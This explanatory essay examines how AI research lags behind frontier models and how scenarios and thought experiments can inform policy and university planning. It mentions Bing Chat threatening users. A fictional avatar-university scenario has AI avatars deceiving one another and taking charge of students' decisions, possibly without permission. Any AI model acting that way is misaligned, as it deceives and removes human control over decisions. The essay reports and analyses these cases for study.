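# Playing through scenarios to reason about AI's future when evidence arrives too late

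## Why studies of AI describe earlier systems

Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe systems that newer ones have already overtaken. Researchers need months, sometimes years, to plan a study, run it, analyse the data and publish. The companies behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new models every few weeks or months. This creates an evidence lag, which is a gap in time or capability between the system a study tested and the best system available when somebody reads the study. The most capable models available at a given date are called frontier models.

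The lag is a practical problem for anyone who must make decisions about AI before good evidence exists, such as a government writing rules or a university planning exams. One response is to produce better evidence faster. Another is to set up a possible future situation, work through it step by step, draw recommendations from it, and then revise the initial assumptions and aims. The need for the second approach depends on how large the lag is and which conclusions it makes unreliable.

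### One trial, from the laboratory to the reader

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. Biosecurity specialists care because the same help might let an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

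The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could also have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without; at the actual rates, it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI did get further through the procedures, however, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A pooled analysis estimated their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a modest one remains possible.

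The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, which is fast for a randomised trial. In that time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the day after the paper's date, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed before the end of July 2026.

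A list of names does not show how far the models had moved. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 different tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model ranks higher if it does well on the harder tests. The numbers mean nothing alone (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience), but the differences between models can be compared. On that scale, with scores from Epoch AI, the trial's history looks like this:

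| Moment | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trial begins, June 2025 | o3, the strongest model on the trial's initial list | 147.1 |
| Two weeks before the trial ends, August 2025 | GPT-5, which participants could use from its release | 150.0 |
| Paper appears, February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest model then available | 156.2 |
| Four months after the paper, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

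For most of the trial, then, participants worked with models at least nine points below the best one available when the paper appeared, and fifteen below the best one available the following June. As a rough guide, Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

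The result remains evidence about the models of mid-2025, and the paper's title includes that date. Hong and colleagues also warn that their figures may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models, because both the tools and people's skill in using them were changing.

### How large the lag is

Three audits from 2026 put numbers on the lag across many studies. They measure different distances, so their figures do not line up neatly.

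In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic work for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model in medicine, law, programming, education or another applied field. They used a language model to code the titles and abstracts, and checked its coding against a sample that two people had coded. For each paper, they compared the index score of the strongest model tested with that of the strongest model on the market at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that allowed the comparison, and it grew by about four points with each year of publication.

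The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed testing dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found a testing date in only 18.4% of the papers they could examine in full, and for the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a full year instead, the median falls to 3.83; if they assume no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that state a date and that the index covers, the median is 3.52. That may not be the true value for the whole literature, because medical papers state their dates far more often than programming papers do, and authors who report dates may well choose models more carefully too. Still, the gap at the time of testing is uncertain by a factor of about four.

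This matters less to a reader than to the auditors. The reader wants to know how far the tested model was behind the best one on the day the paper came out, and the calculation with no delay gives nearly that figure. The gap is about 15 points, or roughly a year of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. Even this may be somewhat high, because many papers give the model's name only as "ChatGPT", and the audit counts these as tests of GPT-3.5, an old and weak model. A more generous reading of the name lowers the main estimate from 10.45 to 9.01.

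Slow publication cannot explain the whole gap. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. Cost and limited access may explain some of this, though Gringras and Salahshoor do not estimate how much each cause contributes. They do estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, so someone who reads only the abstract may not realize there is a lag.

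In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the lag in time instead of capability. It draws on 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 whose title or abstract names a model that could be dated, it counts the time from the release of the newest such model to the record's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that rise is automatic, since a model with no further releases gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023, the mean would have reached almost eleven quarters. They did move to newer systems, but at little more than half the pace needed to hold the lag steady.

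Randomised trials, which medicine generally ranks as its strongest evidence on treatments, did badly on this measure. The median trial named a model that had come out 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). After adjusting for publication date, the trials' models were 4.62 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this is because trialists choose old models when they could choose newer ones, not because trials are slow. The difference disappears when they look only at model families that were still receiving new releases, and 62% of the trials had tested a family whose developer had stopped updating it.

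That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The comparison among current families contains only 22 trials. It also assumes that each study used the newest release of its model family available at publication, so a trial that spent a year on an early GPT-4 counts as a test of a later version, and the data don't show the delay. Slowness itself also makes a trial more likely to end up with a discontinued family. GPT-3.5, for example, was a natural choice in early 2023 but obsolete three years later. Choice of model surely matters, but these data can't separate its effect from that of the trial's duration.

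*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) is the smallest audit and the easiest to check, because it includes the full coding of its 40 studies, which appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono picked the studies for variety, coded them alone with help from a chatbot, and makes no claim about how common such delays are in the field. Counting from the newest model also understates the delay in some studies. In the laboratory trial, the newest model was GPT-5, which was 195 days old when the paper appeared, but participants had access to o3 from the first day, and that model was 308 days old by then.

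Iacono more usefully distinguishes the age of a model from the currency of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the systems have changed. A ranking of models may be out of date after the next release, while a finding about how much students trust a chatbot may hold for years. The laboratory trial contains both kinds of finding. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, which a better model could plausibly correct. But both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was learning manual technique, and a chatbot that writes better answers may not help much with that. A higher index score is not by itself good evidence that beginners would now succeed, since the models of mid-2025 already did very well on written biology tests and that made little difference in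 the laboratory. The trial does not settle which of the two obstacles mattered more, which is what a policymaker would most like to know.

### Acting early and acting late

The difficulty is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and laws have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still correct when they turn out badly, because he did not think better foresight would solve the problem. His advice remains a serious alternative to any method that tries to reason about the future in detail.

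*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition of an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

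In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting at least provides knowledge of the technology in question, whereas with AI it may provide knowledge of a system that hardly anyone still uses. Suppose that another team had started repeating the laboratory trial on the day the paper appeared. On the same timetable, its last session would have fallen in mid-April 2026 and its paper in mid-October, and it would have missed every model released after mid-April, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A government unsure whether to require, say, stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would have a second result but much the same doubt about current models. A quicker study and better reporting of what researchers tested and when would reduce that doubt but not remove it, so the decision would still rest partly on reasoning about systems that nobody has tested yet.

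### Scenarios, forecasts and related terms

People who reason this way use several words that are easy to confuse. An invented example can show how they differ. A university biology department has to redesign its practical course for students arriving in 2029.

The staff start from a projection, an assumption about how AI or society will develop that they take as given. They assume that by 2029 students can wear glasses through which an AI assistant watches the bench and corrects mistakes as they happen. They build a scenario on this projection, describing a possible future and the steps that lead to it. Students come to rely on the glasses, and pass rates rise. The department cuts the hours of its human demonstrators. Then the graduates take jobs in hospital laboratories, which ban the glasses to protect patients' data, and find that they cannot keep a cell culture alive. The staff don't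 have to believe that this is the likely course of events. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that someone can later score. An example is "There is a 60% chance that by September 2029 at least half of the country's biology departments will allow such glasses in practical examinations."

Playing the scenario through means taking it one step at a time and asking who acts, what follows, and what must be true for it to follow. For example, the cut in demonstrators' hours follows only if the person who controls the budget looks at pass rates and has no measure of what students can do alone. A reader who went through the story quickly would probably miss this condition, which the department can check today.

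A thought experiment is an imagined case set up to answer a stated question by reasoning rather than observation. For example, two students might hand in equally healthy cultures, one grown with the glasses and one without. The staff can argue now about whether both should get the same mark, regardless of how often such a pair will turn up. A scenario can serve the same purpose once someone asks a definite question about it, such as whether a yearly test without the glasses would have spared the graduates their trouble. Thought-experimental design means using such cases to work out and test a course of action before the situation it is meant for exists.

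The argument about marks soon turns to independence, the ability to do the work unaided. Independence is a value here, something people think matters for its own sake. An objective is a concrete aim that serves a value, such as that yearly test. The department may have to change one without the other. If the play-through suggests that hospitals will adopt the glasses too, the staff might drop the unaided test and instead test whether students can catch the assistant's mistakes, because they still care about independence.

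## The case for better and faster evidence

The obvious response to outdated evidence is to gather newer evidence, but a study also remains largely useful after the model it tested is retired. Careless reporting makes many studies harder to use than they need to be, which authors could fix with a few sentences. Researchers can also run experiments on some technologies before anyone has built them. Anyone who wants to reason from scenarios should know how much these approaches can achieve, because a scenario is a poor substitute for a measurement that someone could have made.

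### What an old study can still tell

Iacono contrasts two ways of reporting the same experiment. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" describes one model at a stated time, so later models can't make it false. "Large language models achieve 68%" may be wrong by the following spring, because the group of systems it describes keeps changing.

Some decisions require evidence about an older model. A hospital that still runs a product built on GPT-4o needs evidence about GPT-4o, however many models have come out since. Age alone also does not show that a result would change with a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models were behind the frontier, but they did not rerun any of the studies, and they say they do not know which conclusions a newer model would overturn.

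Findings about why something happens also tend to outlast scores. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes experiments from about a decade earlier in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a machine. Each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. People cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. The software was primitive by today's standards, but the explanation concerns the human player, so it may still hold when a customer haggles with an airline's AI agent. The effect may be weaker there, because later studies found that a machine's appearance affects how people treat it, and a fluent agent may seem more like a person. Because researchers know the mechanism, they at least know what to check.

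The third argument is that the rate at which scores rise may stay fairly steady, even though any one score goes out of date quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. GPT-5, the best model in August 2025, scored 150. A straight line from there at 12.5 points a year gives about 160.5 for early June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This is not a clean test, because part of that period falls within the data used to calculate the rate. Still, the line is off by about two points, while assuming that the best score had stayed at 150 would be off by 12.5.

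Extrapolation is harder for the outcomes that decision-makers care about, such as how many beginners could assemble a virus, which an index score does not measure. To extrapolate that number, researchers would need at least two trials with the same tasks, and both would have to be larger than the 2025 laboratory trial. So few participants finished that trial that its results would fit almost any trend.

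### What authors would have to state

A reader can only place a result on a trend if the paper states which model produced it and how. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for this, called VERSIO-AI. Medicine already has reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI and for models that predict disease. None of them quite fits the commonest kind of study, in which researchers give an ordinary chatbot a set of questions and score the answers. The 13 items fall into four groups:

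| Group | What authors must state |
|---|---|
| Model (items 1–3) | The exact version, as the provider names it; the provider and the means of access; the dates of testing |
| Tier and comparison (items 4–6) | Which tier of the model family they tested, and why; whether their claim concerns the frontier, a product in use or that tier alone; what they compared the model with |
| Configuration (items 7–11) | Whether they switched on the reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering; how much effort they allowed it; any tools or search; any software that guided the model through several steps; how they wrote the prompts |
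| Evaluation (items 12–13) | The sampling settings and the number of runs; how the conclusion follows from the evidence, with any caveats |

The same model can perform very differently depending on how it is configured. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of a set of programming tasks at its strongest setting. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine successive downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and plainer prompts, would reduce this to 9.9%. Their estimate illustrates how losses could build up but does not measure them, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from those tasks, and each of those three also changes the model. Yet few papers give readers enough detail to judge the effect of configuration. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% state in the full text whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied to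 their model.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model, the kind of claim and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Most authors could comply by adding about two sentences. A paper that tests a cheap "mini" model and presents the result as the state of the art would fail on the kind of claim, but it could pass if it claimed only to describe a widely used product. A companion document gives different grounds for rejection, the exact model and the date of testing, and the two versions have not been reconciled. The companion document's rule is better for dealing with lag, because a reader who knows the model and the date can look up what else was available.

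Better reporting does not give researchers newer models, so Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that funders pay for access to frontier models. They do not estimate how much either change would narrow the gap, but they plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. Their free tool, FrontierLag, lets a reader enter a paper's identifier and see how far behind the frontier its model was.

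### Refreshing only the claims that age

Repeating every study after every release would be expensive and often achieve little. Iacono proposes instead that authors decide which of their claims depend on having a current model. Rankings, accuracy and claims about what AI can or cannot do need the most attention, and a single major release may be enough reason to recheck them. A product's refusals, speed and cost can change whenever the company alters it, even if the model's name stays the same. Patterns of error are less predictable, so authors should retest a few typical failures. Findings about trust, learning or how an institution works usually last longer, unless they depend on what the model could do.

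Of the laboratory trial's claims, the completion rates most need updating. The wrong DNA sequences are an error pattern that a researcher could check in an afternoon by asking a new model the same questions.

Iacono calls such a partial repeat a sentinel bridge. Before seeing any new results, researchers choose a small set of cases, favouring difficult or dangerous ones that could change the conclusion. They run these on the newer model and publish the outcome as a dated supplement, leaving the original analysis unchanged. When a journal accepts their paper, they also add a note on what has changed since they collected the data and name an event or date that will prompt the next review. Few studies do this. Of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit, 35 included a model family that already had a successor by publication, but only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

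Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Iacono describes it as a proposal and lists as an open question whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. The laboratory trial gives a reason for doubt. A small rerun tests the model, but the claim that matters is about what a person can do with the model, and better answers may not fix that person's poor manual technique.

That claim needs a repeated trial with people. Researchers could keep the tasks fixed and recruit a new group every few months, giving each group the latest models. Every round would need its own control group without AI, because people's computer skills and the quality of ordinary web pages also change, and reusing last year's control group would mix those changes up with the effect of the model. Researchers could publish the results as numbered versions of one study. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the UK AI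 Security Institute, a government body that tests models, already treats single results as snapshots and looks for the trajectory. However, rerunning automated tests costs much less than bringing 150 people into a laboratory for eight weeks, so such series will probably track model capabilities long before they track how people use the models.

### Experiments on technology that does not exist yet

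Rahwan and colleagues want to go further and collect evidence before the technology arrives, using a method they call science fiction science. Researchers simulate a future technology, randomly assign present-day participants to different versions of it, and compare what the participants do or say they would do.

The simplest simulations are written descriptions, and some participants will fill the gaps in them from films they have seen. Pictures, mock apps and virtual reality leave fewer gaps. In "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden person supplies abilities that no machine has yet. One such experiment examined whether people obey a robot boss. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, while experimenters watched through cameras and controlled its speech and decisions. In some of the most expensive simulations, crews live in purpose-built habitats as if on a mission to Mars. More realism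 is not always better, because a vivid setting can steer people towards the future the experimenters had in mind.

Their best-known example concerns driverless cars. In studies published from 2016, participants imagined a fully autonomous car that could not avoid a crash and had to spare some people at the expense of others. Researchers assigned them different hypothetical regulations and asked whether they would support a government that imposed the rule and whether they would buy the car. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred a car that put its passengers first. A regulator who asked only what people wanted as citizens would probably have underestimated buyers' resistance.

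A later experiment, the Moral Machine, put the dilemmas online as pairs of pictures, and visitors chose which outcome the car should bring about. It used a conjoint design, in which several features vary from one choice to the next, so researchers can work out from many choices how much weight people give to each. The site collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, which revealed differences between cultures. Nobody could buy a fully autonomous car when the work began, but by 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco.

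With 40 million decisions, chance is not much of a worry. But we can't infer from the sample size that someone who clicks on a picture will vote or spend money in the same way, and people who seek out a website about moral dilemmas may not be typical of those who will ride in the cars. Rahwan and colleagues recognize that an ordinary experiment can be checked against the world it is meant to describe, while theirs describes a world that does not exist and may never exist.

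They name three ways such a study can go wrong. Participants may misjudge how they would feel or behave, which people often do even when the situation is familiar. The experimenters may simulate the wrong technology. For example, surveys twenty years ago asked whether people would accept nanotechnology that improved their thinking, but the field did not develop in that direction. Or society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers. More realistic simulations help only with the first problem.

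To limit the other two, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that already exist at least as a small prototype, effects that appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment, and changes of moderate size. They advise researchers who study AI to break it into narrow applications and leave out its most far-reaching consequences. They also worry that officials will trust a precise number too much when the assumptions behind it are weak.

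The biology department's smart glasses would suit the method well. A demonstrator in the next room could watch a student's bench through a camera and give corrections through an earpiece. Half the class would work this way for a term while the other half had ordinary teaching, and then both halves would grow cells without help. The department would have an estimate of how much the glasses would reduce its students' skill, years before it could buy a pair.

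### Whether policy should wait for the evidence

All of this takes time, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and sixteen co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They accepted that governments would act under uncertainty, but argued that policies with heavy commitments should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. The same year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on advanced AI, arguing in part that regulation must be based on empirical evidence.

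A rule based on a mistaken guess costs money and may leave the real danger untouched. Advocates of better evidence therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. The laboratory trial could measure this because it included a group without AI. Beginners in that group made progress too, so a study of only beginners with a chatbot would not have shown how much the chatbot helped.

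Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence accumulates unevenly. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report that others could learn from. Harms that are hard to measure get studied less. And a disaster without precedent leaves no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without catastrophe before it exploded in 1986. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect all of these problems.

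They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for years answered calls for regulation by asking for more research. They add that the 2024 article did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. Those ties are a reason to read the article more carefully, but its argument could still be right, and despite the history of tobacco, people who ask for evidence aren't necessarily stalling.

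More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a certain use, limit what a company may do with an AI system. Process rules govern how the company works, and may require it to register a large model, assess the risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that a government needs process rules more when it knows less, because those rules produce the information it lacks. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of these fully in place, while the United States and the United Kingdom had one each.

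Companies may object to the paperwork, but Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts. They also respond to the worry that reporting will lead to stricter laws, arguing that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Advocates of evidence-based policy have since moved a long way towards their critics' position. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 article offered only vague milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, when a reasonable taxonomy already existed. By 2025 the advocates were asking governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and give legal protection to outside researchers, who can breach a company's terms of service just by testing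 its safeguards. They also acknowledged the tobacco precedent and recommended measures that would be useful regardless of what AI turns out to do, such as tighter controls by the suppliers of biological materials.

The two camps now largely agree that governments should require more information. They still disagree about costly, hard-to-reverse restrictions meant to prevent a danger that nobody has observed. One side wants strong evidence before imposing them, while the other thinks that waiting for it guarantees delay in the cases where delay could be worst. More data on today's models will not settle this, because the disagreement is about whether a society should be more willing to risk restricting AI needlessly or acting too late.

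### What faster evidence cannot reach

If all these repairs succeed, authors will report exactly what they tested, outsiders will examine each model before its release, and evidence about current systems will arrive with almost no lag. But nobody will be able to test next year's system, because it won't exist yet. Researchers can roughly estimate its scores from trends. They can also use a hidden demonstrator to stand in for one of its abilities, but only if somebody has already guessed which ability will matter.

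Effects on institutions are even harder to study. The biology department could measure how well its students work after a term with the earpiece, but it could not learn from this whether the person who controls the budget would cut the demonstrators' hours, or whether hospitals would later ban the glasses. Organisations would make these decisions over several years, partly in response to one another. Rahwan and colleagues advise against experiments on such slow effects, and careful reporting would not make up for the missing data.

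The advocates of evidence run into this limit in their own programme. They favour "if-then" rules, which state in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. These rules appeal because people who disagree about when or whether a capability will arrive can still agree on the response. But someone has to decide on that response before the evidence appears. To plan for a model that can coach a beginner through assembling a virus, for example, officials have to work out who would have access to it, which orders DNA suppliers could refuse and how long a new rule would take to have any effect, even though no laboratory can yet test such a model.

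## The case for thought-experimental design

Officials who plan for a model that nobody can test yet have to work through the scenario in their heads, either casually or with some method. Education researchers in Germany have tried to turn thought experiments into a method for working out how universities should teach and examine students who already have AI at hand. Software engineers have since used thought experiments to write rules for their own research.

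### What surveys and trials leave out

*Selbstbestimmtes Handeln mit KI in der Hochschule* ("Self-determined action with AI in higher education") appeared in an Austrian journal on higher education in February 2025. In it, Reinmann, Watanabe and colleagues argue that careless use of AI could leave students and academics less able to act on their own judgement, even if nobody intends this. Students who let a chatbot do their writing may never learn to write. A university that collects data on everything may come to trust automated judgements over considered human ones. Tutoring that fits each student perfectly may give students less reason to work with one another.

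In their view, existing research does little to clarify these risks. The number of studies has grown enormously since 2022, but most describe how students and lecturers use chatbots and what they think of them, then recommend skills to teach. Those recommendations depend on what a university is for, which the studies seldom discuss. For example, a survey can show that most students let a chatbot summarise their reading, but it can't settle whether lecturers should teach them to check the summaries or get them to read the books.

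Part of this argument would equally support collecting more data. Reinmann and colleagues note that no systematic studies of skill loss in higher education exist, and the natural remedy is to run some. The biology department could start with its hidden demonstrator. They also describe the literature from their own reading, without counting studies, and have a stake in the matter, since they mention difficulties with their own applications to large funders. Their case is stronger on questions of value, because even a precise measurement of how much writing skill students lose would not establish how much that skill is worth.

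They want to add theoretical and design-based research to empirical research. In theoretical research, scholars sharpen concepts, examine reasons and think through possible situations, sometimes with thought experiments. Their model for this is a 2023 opinion in which the German Ethics Council used philosophical ideas about action and authorship to judge AI in medicine, schools, public communication and administration, though not in universities. In design-based research, a team designs a way of teaching, tries it in a real course, studies what happens, and then revises both the teaching and the theory behind it, usually several times. The two fit together well because a thought experiment can suggest a course format that a team can then test in a design cycle.

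They say only that generative AI now develops so fast that empirical researchers struggle to study its effects systematically. Filipović, Burchardt and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The March 2025 paper presents the results of a working group at the Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a government-funded think tank on digital change in German universities. Gabi Reinmann, a member of the group, wrote the relevant passage with Nicolaus Wilder and Antje Michel. They argue that waiting for empirical evidence takes too long. By the time the first results on ChatGPT came in, the product was already two versions further on, so findings about its invented facts described only the past. In their view, a university that only measures the present will always run behind and may end up unable to act.

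Their solution is to design possible scenarios as thought experiments and play them through. The group starts from empirical findings and projects a future from them. It can then examine, test and if necessary renegotiate values and aims, which data cannot provide. When something new comes along, the group can add it to the scenario immediately and think through what changes.

The claim about versions goes too far, because an old study can still reveal a trend or mechanism that outlasts the product. But the point about values holds however quickly researchers work. Even if they could test every model on the day of its release, a university would still have to decide whether it wants its graduates to write unaided.

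### How a thought experiment is built

Reinmann (2024) had already divided the thought experiment into three parts in an essay on research into AI at universities. The introduction contains a question, stated or implied. The scenario describes something that is not the case, and the analysis draws conclusions. In a short text, the three parts are often not clearly separated. The scenario can be bizarre or ordinary, and it is usually brief and concrete.

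Thought experiments serve different purposes. An author may want to illustrate a principle she already holds, or to argue for or against one. She may want to test a principle by following its consequences to see whether people still accept them or recoil. Or she may have no result in mind and use the scenario to come up with new ideas. Readers should ask which purpose a scenario serves, because a story written to illustrate a view is not further evidence for it.

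Reinmann also describes the devices that philosophers use to construct such cases, and suggests how some of them could serve research on AI:

| Device | A well-known example | A use for AI in universities |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending not to know something | John Rawls asks which rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it | Suppose we did not know how universities had reacted to chatbots |
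| Reversing something familiar | John Searle imagines a person who follows a computer's rules by hand | Suppose people had to carry out the machine's work from the inside |
| Playing with time | A traveller goes back and prevents his own grandfather from having children | Move the relationship between people and machines into the past or the future |
| Variation | Judith Thomson changes one detail after another in the case of a runaway tram | Give every student an artificial companion, then send robots into the classrooms, then offer implanted chips, and compare people's reactions |

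Petra Gehring, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses another device for her main example, a fictional analogy. She imagines a pharmaceutical company called Open Imagination that gives away a pleasant-tasting powder. For a few hours, the powder makes people fluent and witty, even in foreign languages. They learn nothing from it, and about 20% of what they produce is wrong without their noticing. The company puts packets in letterboxes and ships containers of the powder to schools, with no warning to the authorities. Soon hardly anyone wants to stay sober, schools plan to teach unaided writing only to gifted pupils who pay for it, and people no longer know whether others mean what they say.

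The powder stands for ChatGPT, and Gehring uses it to illustrate a view she already held, that politicians have avoided their responsibility for such products. No government would let a company distribute a drug this way, so a reader who thinks chatbots need no testing before release has to explain how they differ from drugs. There may be a good answer, perhaps that text does not act directly on the body. The 20% figure describes the chatbots of its day and will go out of date, but the question of who should have checked the product first will stay relevant for longer.

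### A university of avatars

Reinmann (2025) later wrote a thought experiment of her own. In it, one of Europe's largest universities offers every professor an avatar, an AI-controlled digital double that looks like the professor and has learned from the professor's publications and lectures. Professors who accept must make the avatar available as a tutor to all students of their subject. In return they teach less and do more research. The university reduces the number of student tutors as the avatars arrive.

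At first everything improves. The avatars answer questions precisely and at any hour, and students learn much more in less time. Sceptical professors see how well their colleagues are doing and join in. The university saves money and repairs its run-down campus, where people now like to meet. Students chat to professors about their conversations with the avatars as if the professors had been there, and the professors find this funny.

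Encouraged, the university gives each new student a second avatar, a "buddy" who looks however the student wants, perhaps like the person they would like to be. The buddy looks after the student's health and mood and blocks distractions. Students feel less lonely and less anxious. Demand for counselling and other services drops, so the university cuts them, along with the last student tutors. Enrolments rise, fewer students drop out, and other universities send delegations to learn how it is done.

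Then people start to avoid each other. Students find each other tiring and unpredictable compared with their buddies. Professors no longer laugh when students confuse them with their avatars. The university shrinks its campus and spends the savings on AI research. The students feel left behind and secretly make avatars of themselves, which the university first deplores and then approves as good preparation for working life. But the student avatars are hard to control and trick the buddies. When the professors' avatars notice that standards are falling, they create more avatars to make important decisions about the students' studies. The professors find out when they happen to meet some desperate students on what is left of the campus. After the press reports the affair, the university's management tells everyone not to endanger the university's place in the world rankings.

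The story follows the three meanings of the Latin word *tutor*, which Reinmann gives as keeper, protector and legal guardian. The professors' avatars keep the subject, the buddies protect the students, and the last avatars take charge of them. The early steps are close to reality, since universities were already running pilots with both kinds of avatar and the first studies had found benefits for learning. The later steps are increasingly speculative, and she calls the end dystopian and rather abrupt.

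Reinmann looks for the turning points in her story. Researchers often recommend that universities combine AI tutors with human ones. The university in her story starts this way but gradually loses the balance. Nobody decides to abolish human contact, but each step saves money or pleases somebody. She doubts that a real university would easily resist this pull. She also notices a contradiction in the research on trust, where some authors want students to be critical of AI tutors while others look for ways to make students trust them more. In her story, trust comes first and success depends on it, so by the time students have reason to be critical, they have already given up much of their independence.

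She judges all this by the value of humane education, which for her includes self-determination, reason, responsibility and solidarity. She thinks the avatar university ultimately becomes unbearable less because of the loneliness than because of the loss of control over one's own decisions. She ends with questions rather than rules, asking how much a university should give up for efficiency and how it would recognise when an advantage turns into a danger.

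A university that wants advice from the story has to go further and ask what must be true for each step to happen. The last step is the weakest because it could happen in two ways that would call for different safeguards. Either somebody gave the avatars the power to create new ones and decide students' affairs, or the avatars took it without permission. An early step is more useful. The number of student tutors falls as the avatars spread, and nobody has made the cuts conditional on what students lose, so when the students need other people again, hardly anybody is left to help. Even a university that finds the ending absurd can check now whether its own tutoring budget would shrink in the same way, and it could keep some tutors for a few years until it knows more.

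### From aims to recommendations

Reinmann warns that there is no manual for thought experiments. Filipović and colleagues' working group comes closest, because they describe how they went from the aims of a university to advice for the people who run it. The group's nine members, who met from December 2023 to December 2024, included specialists in AI, ethics and teaching, a ministry official and a university president.

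The group began with three aims for universities, taken from a German advisory council on science: to teach scholarship, help students develop as persons and prepare them for work. It then asked which values lie behind each aim. Scholarship depends on integrity, which includes honest methods and crediting authors. Personal development depends on autonomy, and preparation for work is connected with fair chances and being able to take part in society.

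Next it asked how AI affects these aims and values. Do any of them take on a new meaning because of the technology? Do the conditions for achieving them change? And how could responsible use of AI strengthen them? To approach these questions, the group built scenarios in four steps:

1. The whole group matched the values to situations in teaching and research, listed what drives or obstructs change in each, and worked out the underlying tension.
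2. Two members sharpened these tensions into definite problems.
3. Small teams with the relevant expertise turned the problems into scenarios.
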